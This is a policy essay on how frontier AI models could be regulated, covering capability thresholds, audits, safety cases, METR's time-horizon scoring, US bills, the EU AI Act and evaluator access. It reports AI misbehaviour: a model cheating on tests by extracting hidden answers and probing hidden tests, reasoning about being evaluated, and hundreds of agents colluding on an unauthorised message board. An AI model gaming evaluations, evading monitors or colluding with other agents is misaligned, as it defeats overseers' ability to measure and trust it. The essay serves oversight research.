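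These figures, like the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, only determine who must be examined, so a regulator could apply them correctly and still approve every dangerous model.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must act, for example by adding safeguards, notifying the government or stopping. ARI would require developers to set such thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. An outsider with access to the model can repeat the capability tests, but people first have to agree on which abilities are dangerous and what safeguards each level requires. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) says that AI has "no common measuring stick", whereas every hazard category for nuclear facilities has its own safeguards. It proposes that federal science, defence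 and health agencies publish similar hazard levels for AI within six months.

Other criteria concern the harm a model might cause. California's law defines catastrophic risk as an outcome that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Anthropic's draft bill uses similar figures, but CNA reports that the bill counts only harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. A model that could cause $2 billion in damage in some other way would therefore pass.

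### Keeping a promise and being safe

California's law relies heavily on developers' own promises. A large developer must publish a safety framework, update it every year and follow it. According to Brookings, the framework must cover areas including technical standards, independent assessments, internal governance, the security of unreleased weights and plans for handling incidents. The developer largely decides what to promise in each area.

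An auditor can often reach a firm conclusion about whether a developer kept the promises in its own framework. Suppose a framework says that two senior employees will review the results of dangerous-capability tests before every release. The auditor finds two signatures dated before the release and reports that the developer complied. The finding would be the same if the tests were weak or both employees misread the results. A competitor that promised ten reviewers and used nine would fail, even if its model were much safer. Auditing developers only against their own frameworks therefore gives them a reason to promise less.

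California at first lacked even this limited check. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depended on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The state has since passed a law on independent verification organisations, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Illinois will require annual compliance audits from 2028, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam notes in *United States*.

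ARI's blueprint separates two kinds of assessment that are often conflated under the word "audit". Compliance assurance checks whether the developer follows its framework, and adequacy assurance checks whether that framework meets federal minimum standards. In the example above, a federal standard might require that the testers had no part in building the model and had access to it for at least three weeks. A developer with two signatures and a two-day test would pass on compliance and fail on adequacy. ARI would eventually let private auditors help judge compliance but would never let them judge adequacy, because that judgment influences what the next federal standards should require.

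The demand for binding standards set by government rather than by companies has fairly broad support. ARI (2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked for such standards in a letter to Senate leaders. California Governor Gavin Newsom released similar recommendations for the state in November, Random Lengths News reported. Senator Maria Cantwell would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set the standards, with audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

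The best argument for waiting to set standards is that nobody yet knows what they should contain. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, warn that governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious risks if they delay. They defend California's law as a way out of this dilemma. Under the law, developers, which have much of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. Later laws can draw on what officials have learned.

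ARI's blueprint doesn't fully answer this objection, because it explains who would decide what is adequate in much more detail than what "adequate" means. It lists the dangers each framework must address and requires developers to explain why their tests are sufficient. It also forbids the regulator to let safety margins shrink from one review to the next, even if better science allows it to relax a technical requirement. But these margins have no unit of measurement, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether the regulator had followed this rule. Written minimum standards would still be a considerable improvement, since a court or committee could at least compare a decision with a text the developer did not write.

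### Judging a safety case

A safety case requires the developer itself to argue that its system is safe. The developer might claim that its chat service cannot give an amateur useful help with a biological weapon. It would divide this into smaller claims, for example that the model lacks certain knowledge, that filters block most dangerous requests, and that staff would notice anyone who kept trying. It would then give evidence for each claim, and a reviewer would look for weak steps. This approach suits a field where designs change quickly, because a developer can use any safeguard it can defend. An outsider who can read the case can also identify exactly where it fails.

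Regulators must still use judgment to decide whether a safety case's argument is good enough. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people. But in 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case should have revealed the danger, but the people preparing it had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe and treated the work largely as paperwork. A regulator that relies on safety cases should therefore publish in advance what would make it reject one, and later show that it has sometimes rejected one.

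### One model, three scores

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can depend on a scoring rule. METR measures a model's time horizon. As it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it estimates how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred tasks, most of them in software, and runs the model six times on every task. It then fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the probability *P* that the model succeeds on a task that takes a person *t* hours is:

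*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*)

*k* determines how steeply success declines as tasks get longer, and *H* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *H*, the probability of success is one half, so a model with a two-hour time horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR (2026) had tested with the same basic software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended on how METR treated such attempts.

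| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Result under a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Pass |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fail |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported | Fail |

When METR discarded the attempts, it had no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. Counting them as successes gave a figure of nearly seven working weeks (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*), although the tasks take people at most about a day. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

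The last column of the table shows the result under a hypothetical law that bans the release of any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. The same model, with the same recorded behaviour, passes or fails depending on the scoring rule. An official who could choose the rule after seeing the results could decide whether the model passes, so the criterion has to include the scoring rule, and the regulator should publish that rule before the test.

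METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure would also be a poor choice for this law. That rule makes sense when METR wants to know whether a model can do the work as set. But under a safety limit, a model that cheats more gets a lower score and passes more easily, even if it could have done the task honestly. Skill at exploiting software bugs is also worrying in itself. Counting every cheat as a success could overstate a model's ability, because a model that finds the answer by cheating has not shown that it could work it out. A regulator would probably do better to fix the bugs and repeat the test, and to withhold a pass until there is enough data from honest attempts.

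The law would also have to say which figure the regulator uses. METR's interval of 5 to 40 hours includes the 24-hour limit, so a developer would pass on the central estimate but fail on the upper end. People also have to decide what counts as cheating. At METR, software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers then examine them. METR believes the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the regulator should standardize the wording too.

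The 24-hour limit would also need new tasks, because METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measurements above 16 hours. But new tasks can change the scores of old models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that a new set of tasks and new testing software raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent and lowered its estimate for a version of GPT-4 by 57 percent. A model that scored 16 hours would fail if a revision raised its score by 55 percent, to almost 25 hours.

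METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems reasonable, but an outsider can't verify the conclusion just by comparing a time horizon with a limit.

### What a nuclear regulator can count

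The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has worked with a vague legal test for decades. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety, which Congress never defined. The commission presumes that a plant provides this protection if it follows the commission's detailed regulations. The phrase has legal force even though it contains no number. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires, but could do so when asking for more.

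The commission added numerical targets in 1986, when it published its safety goals. For an average person living within a mile of a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. Since about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, the goal for prompt deaths is about 5 in 10 million a year. The goals guide the commission's regulations, but they are not licence conditions, and a plant that misses them does not automatically lose its licence. The commission's staff use simpler benchmarks derived from the goals, such as no more than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation.

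Engineers can estimate the frequency of core damage by breaking an accident into parts. Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 25 years, each of its two emergency generators fails 2 percent of the time, and staff fail to restore power in time in one case out of ten. If these failures are independent, the frequency of core damage from this sequence is:

0.04 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0000016 per year

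That is about once in 600,000 years. But if a shared fault also disables both generators once in every 1,000 emergencies, the risk is about 3.5 times as large. Engineers repeat this calculation for many sequences and add up the results.

The method's usefulness depends on failure-rate data. Operators regularly test their generators and record the failures, so an outsider can question the 2 percent figure. The total is much harder to check directly, because if all of the roughly 94 American reactors exactly met the core-damage benchmark, an accident would occur only about once a century. An AI risk ceiling would create some of the same difficulty with rare catastrophes, but nuclear regulators can at least test the parts of their estimate. The estimate can still omit something important. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami disabled nearly all of the emergency generators at once, which no record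 of routine generator failures would have predicted.

The commission has increasingly used these estimates in what it calls risk-informed licensing. Since 1998 it has let operators use them to justify changes to existing plants. In 2019 Congress told it to write risk-informed rules for new kinds of reactor. The commission's 2024 draft left the 1986 goals out of the rule itself and would have let applicants propose their own overall measure of risk, subject to approval. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a broad revision of the commission's regulations, including an 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors. Risk is harder to estimate for new designs because they have little operating history, and this problem is worse for AI.

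Most of the numbers in such a calculation do not exist for frontier AI. Nobody has decades of records showing how often a monitoring system misses a model's attempt to escape, and a rate measured on one model may not apply to its successor a few months later. Safeguards can also fail together, for instance if a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another and both tend to miss the same things.

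A more basic difficulty is that an AI model, unlike a generator, may behave differently when it is being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. METR warned that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. A falling failure rate, which is good news about generators, could therefore mean that the tests of AI models have stopped working.

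Compulsory incident reports could supply some of the missing data if everyone counts the same events. As a warning, the Institute for Security and Technology cites the law Congress passed in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

### Writing the criteria and protecting the tests

Whoever writes the criteria can determine many of the results in advance. In the EU, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The harm figures in Anthropic's draft would be part of a statute, so only Congress could revise them. ARI would combine the two approaches, with a statute that lists the five dangers and a regulator that could add to the list but not shorten it. The regulator would also update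 the minimum standards and the compute threshold on a fixed cycle, with advice from developers. A fixed cycle makes it harder to change a pass mark to suit a particular company, especially if changes apply only to later tests.

Developers employ so many of the experts that their advice is hard to do without. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modelled on the industry-funded one that oversees American stockbrokers. In response, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy suggest in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* letting AI companies pay for shared testing tools but not for the work of defining "safe" and "tested".

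Nguyen and colleagues also believe there is no settled science of assessing frontier AI. They want the new body to certify developers' processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model's score on one day, and to admit that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. This would avoid some of the trouble with time horizons. But a developer can follow a sound process and still build a dangerous model, so certifying processes partly shares the weakness of compliance audits.

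Publishing a test makes it easier to criticise but also easier to cheat on. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that turned the pollution controls fully on when it recognised the standard laboratory emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and researchers discovered the problem by testing them there. An AI developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model on the answers, deliberately or by accident.

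METR keeps many of its tasks private and requires companies that run models for it not to retain any of the data. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, so secrecy did not fully protect them. Secrecy also has a drawback, because if only the regulator can see the questions, outsiders cannot tell whether the test is too easy.

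A regulator can publish its criteria while keeping its test questions secret. British driving examiners publish what counts as a serious fault but not the routes they use. An AI regulator could publish the abilities it tests, some sample tasks, the pass mark and the rules for scoring cheating and uncertain results. It could also let a second evaluator rescore a sample of the secret tasks, and publish old tasks when it replaces them. Outsiders could then judge whether a test had been fair, though only after the regulator had made its decision.

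## The procedure from submission to decision

Outsiders can judge whether a regulator treated a developer fairly only if they know what the developer submitted, what the evaluators tested, how the developer replied and who made the decision. A good procedure records each of these steps. The three main American bills would leave very different records because they intervene at different stages and assign the testing to different people.

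### What each bill would hold up

Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to his news release, carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime. Independent verification organisations (assessors outside government) would test advanced models, and developers could not release a model without approval. This check would come after training and internal use.

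The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft released by its sponsors, would start testing earlier. Government evaluators inside each developer would test models before staff used them and again before release, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft also includes a power to limit capability growth, which could affect training. Hashim and colleagues mention the power to block only for releases. If the Secretary could not also block internal use, evaluators might find a danger inside the company that nobody had the authority to stop, except in an emergency.

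Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Verification organisations would examine developers and the government could block dangerous models, but the bill would not set binding federal safety standards or generally require developers to obtain approval.

| Law or bill | What needs clearance in advance | Who tests | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Release | Verification organisations | Introduced in the Senate |
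| SAFE AI Act | Tests before internal use and release; Secretary can block release | Government evaluators inside the developer | Discussion draft |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Nothing routinely | Verification organisations | Proposed revision of a House bill |
| EU AI Act | Nothing | AI Office or experts it appoints | In force |

None of the three American proposals is law. Trahan issued a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast reported that there was still no bill text a week later, so many of the known details come from the July 2026 version. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress.

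### Notification and evidence

A procedure starts when the regulator learns of something to examine. The July FRONTIER Act would require developers above certain size thresholds to register with the government, according to PolicyRisk. They would also have to publish a report on each new or substantially modified model, covering its capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that developers could redact trade secrets and material that might endanger security, but anyone could read the rest. However, a developer could publish the report on the day it deployed the model, too late for an outside expert to point out a missing test before deployment.

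Another House bill, the American AI Security Act, would provide earlier notice, but to a much smaller audience. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The public would probably see little of this information because an intelligence agency would hold it.

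Amodei's legislative outline would start the procedure even earlier, with a risk assessment before training, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He said Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If the law required assessments at this stage, a regulator would have the developer's reasons for such a delay on file and could ask a competitor why it had not delayed.

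The file must also identify the model the developer submitted. Software can compute a short code, called a cryptographic hash, from the model's weights. Changing even one weight produces a different code. A developer can give the regulator this code without revealing the weights, and an auditor can later recompute it to check that the model on sale is the one the evaluators tested. The code does not cover the filters, tools and standing instructions around the model, so the file must identify their versions too. Since developers update their models often, the law must specify which changes require a new submission.

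Licensing gives the applicant a strong reason to supply missing evidence. In January 2022, after almost two years of review, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected Oklo's application to build a small reactor in Idaho because the company had not provided enough information about possible accidents and the plant's safety systems. The rejection letter was public, and Oklo was free to apply again. A regulator that has to prove a model is dangerous before acting is in a weaker position, because missing evidence helps the developer.

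### Testing and the developer's reply

A useful test record includes the model version, the tools the model could use, every attempt, the scoring rule and any departure from the original plan. Government evaluators would create this record under the SAFE AI Act, but under the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts verification organisations would create it and the regulator might receive only a report. If a congressional committee later doubted the result, it would have to question the regulator, which would have to ask the verification organisation for the underlying records. The law could shorten this process by giving the regulator a right to the full records from the start.

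There is also a dispute about whether private assessors or the government would be faster. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a private assessment industry would have to start from scratch, and that with only about five developers to assess, government testing could be quicker and more independent. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, argues that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The July FRONTIER Act would ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, to monitor the supply of assessors. But the government would have to recruit from the same small group of experts, usually at lower pay.

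Before deciding, the regulator should give the developer its provisional findings and time to reply. The developer may know that a tool failed during a test, or that the evaluators used an old version of a filter. It may also have a legal defense. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) excludes from "catastrophic risk" information that is already publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. A developer accused of helping people make a weapon could therefore produce a textbook with the same facts. Officials would have to consider whether a model that gathers scattered facts into working instructions provides something substantially different. If the exchange is in writing, a later reviewer can check whether officials answered this point.

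In a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise "due process", which usually means protection for the company facing the decision. The people who would suffer if a model caused a catastrophe have no comparable chance to be heard. In American nuclear licensing, neighbours of a proposed plant can ask for a hearing and challenge specific parts of the application. An AI model has no equivalent group of neighbours, but a law could fund an independent expert to see the confidential file and argue against approval. This would lengthen the procedure but reduce the risk that officials hear only from the developer.

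### Decision, conditions and appeal

A licensing system produces a decision on every model, while a power to block releases produces one only when it is used. If the MONITOR Act became law, each released model would have an approval that a committee could ask to see, with an official responsible for it. If the Commerce Secretary lets a worrying model through under the SAFE AI Act, there may be a critical report from the evaluators but no written explanation from the Secretary for not blocking it. Congress could fix this by requiring a short signed statement for every model the evaluators have tested.

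The FRONTIER Act lacks binding safety standards, so officials cannot identify which standard a blocked model failed or show that an allowed model passed.

The regulator may also approve a model with conditions. For example, it might limit access to vetted customers for three months, require the developer to log attempts to misuse the model, or withhold permission to publish the weights. The regulator should record who checks each condition and when the condition expires. Customers need to see any conditions that affect them, but the regulator and the developer can keep details of the developer's security confidential.

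A developer that loses should be able to appeal to an official who took no part in the decision, and after that to a court. The reviewer normally looks at the file as it stood when the regulator decided. Both sides therefore have a reason to put their evidence in the file early, and officials can't justify a poor decision with reasons they thought of later. But a developer won't appeal if officials wrongly approve its model, so somebody else needs the right to ask for a review.

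### Emergency orders

In an emergency procedure, the government stops a model before hearing from its developer, because a model that is attacking computer networks can do great damage while the developer prepares a reply. The July FRONTIER Act would back emergency orders with civil penalties of up to $10 million and possible criminal charges, according to PolicyRisk. The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, while most of its other measures would wait 18 months. During that time, the Secretary could halt a model without the government standards or resident evaluators that would normally inform the decision.

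An emergency power also depends on prompt information. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies up to 15 days to report an incident to the Homeland Security Department, which is a long delay if the model is still running. The department would then have to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials before acting.

American aviation law lets officials act immediately but subjects their decisions to quick review. The Federal Aviation Administration can revoke a pilot's or an airline's certificate with immediate effect if it finds an emergency. The holder then has two days to dispute that finding before the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency. The board must rule on the dispute within five days and finish the whole appeal within 60. An AI law could use similar time limits. It could also make each emergency order expire unless officials renewed it with written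 reasons, which would stop a temporary order from becoming an unofficial ban.

### The European procedure

In the EU, developers may release a general-purpose model without approval, and the Commission intervenes under Articles 91 to 94 of the AI Act if it finds grounds to. On the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for these models in August 2026.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. Each request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Act's panel of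 independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

Article 93 contains the strongest powers. The Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, to add safeguards if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

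Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks. The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the developer how to challenge it. The developer gets at least ten working days to respond before the authority acts. In urgent cases the authority can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

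The Commission can also settle a case by negotiation. Before it demands information, access or safeguards, the AI Office may open what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding in a formal decision and close the case. The talks may be private, but a court can read the decision and the Commission can enforce it.

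The Commission must publish a list of the models it classifies as having systemic risk, but Articles 91 to 94 of the EU AI Act do not require it to publish its requests or evaluation results. They also set no deadline for completing an evaluation, and a developer can keep selling the model while the evaluation is under way.

### Restrictions without a procedure

The American government restricted models in 2026 without a procedure designed for doing so. An executive order of 2 June told agencies to develop a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and argues that developers would in practice have to take part.

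Within two weeks the government had banned foreigners from using Anthropic's new Fable 5 model. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban chaotic and suggested it might preview how the administration would regulate AI. Anthropic's most advanced models were unavailable for nearly three weeks. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Officials and the companies negotiated the terms and the end of these restrictions largely in private.

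In late July, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still uncertain how reviews under the framework would work, which models counted as frontier models and whether participation was truly voluntary. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

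The government has a serious argument for negotiating. A model that finds flaws in software can help attackers on the day it becomes available, and Congress had not created a licensing procedure for officials to use. Negotiation let them act within days, change the terms as they learned more and keep vulnerabilities secret. Export-control law is well suited to this approach because Congress exempted actions under it from most of the usual requirements for public notice and court review. In August 2022, for example, the government sent the chip maker Nvidia a letter that immediately restricted sales of its most advanced chips to China. The public learned of the letter from Nvidia's report to its investors.

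Speed weakens accountability, however. A company may agree to a "voluntary" restriction because it fears a worse one, and its agreement may leave no decision for anyone to review. Outsiders can't compare the evidence against Anthropic with the evidence against OpenAI, so they can't tell whether officials treated the two alike. Officials who vet a model's first customers also decide which businesses get an early advantage. Stratfor also warns that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models.

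The need for speed justifies acting before the paperwork is ready, but it doesn't explain why there was no published decision several weeks later, or why the framework was still secret months after officials finished it. Officials could have described the danger in general terms without helping attackers. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, the Act's main contribution to accountability would be to replace what may now be only a series of phone calls with a formal decision on each model.

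### When time runs out

Deadlines protect developers from a regulator that delays a decision indefinitely. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with one possible extension of 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it without doing so if the government had not finished in time. A developer that expected a bad result would therefore gain by answering questions slowly. The law could prevent this by starting the review period only once the submission is complete and pausing it while the regulator waits for an answer. Similarly, under American merger law, if officials ask for more information during the first 30 days, the companies generally cannot merge until they have supplied it and another waiting period has passed.

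A backlog can build up quickly. Suppose five developers each submit six models a year, and the regulator has two teams that each take 30 days to review one model. The teams can complete about 24 reviews a year, but they receive 30 models. If developers may release models before the review is finished, about six a year will reach the public without a completed review. If they must wait, the queue will grow by about six models a year, which adds about three months to the wait each year. Extending the review period to 60 days would make the backlog worse if the teams used all the extra time, because they could then complete only about 12 reviews a year.

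Research on American drug approvals suggests that deadlines can also affect the reviews that officials do finish. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to decide most applications within a set time, originally 12 months for a standard drug and later ten. If the FDA misses the target, the drug is not automatically approved, but the agency can get into trouble with Congress and the industry.

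Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that approvals bunched up in the weeks before the FDA's deadlines for reviewing drugs. They compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. For the drugs approved just before a deadline, the odds that a company later withdrew the drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high, and the odds of a later warning of the most serious kind were 4.4 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff also disputed the data and the conclusion.

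In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter and other colleagues (2012) again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines might cut short the last stage of deliberation. Haste is a plausible explanation, though neither study could assign deadlines at random. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review and so be approved close to the deadline, but difficulty would push some past it too, and the 2008 study included those late approvals in its comparison group.

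These results do not show that the FDA would have done better without deadlines. The GAO reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. Companies had withdrawn 3.1 percent of new drugs approved in the eight years before the deadlines began to apply and 3.5 percent of those approved in the eight years after. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that faster approval had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs companies later withdrew had caused the loss of at most about 56,000.

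The balance could be different for frontier AI. A company can stop selling a dangerous drug, and most of the harm falls on patients who took it. A dangerous model can injure people who never used it, and its developer may be unable to recall it. A 30-day limit also leaves far less time than ten months to repeat a doubtful test. For models that could cause irreversible harm, missing the deadline should therefore not lead to automatic approval. Instead, the regulator could be required to publish which tests were unfinished and why, and a more senior official could grant one short extension. If the regulator still had not decided when the extension ended, it would have to refuse the licence or sign an approval listing the tests it had not completed.

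## What outside evaluators may see and publish

A regulator that lists unfinished tests in an approval relies on evaluators who had enough access to the company to know what they hadn't tested. At present, evaluators mostly see what a developer agrees by contract to show them, and the same contract determines what they may tell the public. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed agreements with embedded evaluators in the autumn of 2026. The terms differ a great deal, and a reader who doesn't know them can easily mistake a narrow finding for a broad one.

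### How access limits an evaluator's conclusions

An evaluator who can only send tasks to a finished model, as a customer would, cannot easily rule out rare sabotage. Suppose she gives the model 300 tasks in which it could sabotage its developer's work, and it sabotages none. If the tasks are a fair sample of the model's real work, she can be 95 percent confident that it sabotages less than about 1 percent of tasks, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. But the developer's staff might give the model a million tasks a month, and a 1 percent rate would then mean 10,000 sabotaged tasks a month. She would need about 3 million clean tests to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million. An evaluator with access to the developer's records could instead search the million real tasks for sabotage.

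The sample may also be unfair, since models can behave differently when they know that someone is testing them. And tests of the finished model come too late to catch incidents earlier in development, such as the Hugging Face attack, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out. (Apollo is an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers.)

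Many risks depend on the company as much as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitoring software covers every internal use and how staff respond to its alarms. An evaluator can't learn this by prompting the finished model.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

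| Level | What the auditor works from | What the audit can support | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | Best current practice; proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements | Conclusions about risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
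| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across all relevant systems and processes | More confidence, but a company could still deceive the auditor | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence that would expose a company that was lying | Ruling out any deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

A developer might claim that it monitors all internal use of its models. With the access typical of AAL-1, an auditor might read the company's description of the monitor and test the monitor on some examples. For AAL-2, she might compare the monitor's records with the company's records of computing power, and ask engineers privately whether any team works outside the system. She could still miss a group of chips that the company had left out of both sets of records. AAL-4 would require her to rule that out, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

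Every audit possible today therefore involves some trust in the company. The levels at least show how much. They don't measure how well the company did, so auditors at AAL-2 could conclude with considerable confidence that a developer is dangerous. Several contributors to the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which stand to get more work if companies adopt it, though the argument about access doesn't depend on who makes it.

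### Six days at OpenAI

The METR-led review of the Hugging Face attack shows what a short visit can achieve. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI-safety non-profit, first spent two days on site, and OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones. METR published the results as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

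A program can count how many agents posted on a message board, and a person can check the count. Motives are much harder to establish because someone has to read what the agents wrote and interpret it. Reading 70,000 items at one a minute would take 146 eight-hour days of work, while three people on site for six days have only 18 between them.

The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and acknowledged in their report that the agents had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, or left out key details. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, cite the same review as a sign that evaluators' tools also need evaluation.

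The relevant items that an AI reader misses are a harder problem than its false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 700 of the 70,000 items reveal an agent's motive, and that the AI reader finds 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It would flag 630 relevant items and 3,465 irrelevant ones, so about 85 percent of its flags would be false alarms. The investigators could read all 4,095 flagged items in about nine working days and discard the irrelevant ones. But the 70 relevant items it missed would be among almost 66,000 unflagged ones. If the investigators read a random 1,000 of these, they would expect to find only one relevant item, and would have about a one-in-three chance of finding none.

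The broad finding that hundreds of agents cooperated could still hold despite many such errors. A claim that no agent tried something worse would be far less secure, because a single missed message could disprove it.

A review of one attack also can't show how common such attacks are. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI in November, alleged that this was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. To find out why the agents behaved this way, investigators would also need to study the agents' training. METR's proposed method for investigating incidents includes studying training, reading transcripts and interviewing employees, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Six days leave little time for all three. The visit was still worthwhile, because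 without it the public would have had to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of its own agents.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

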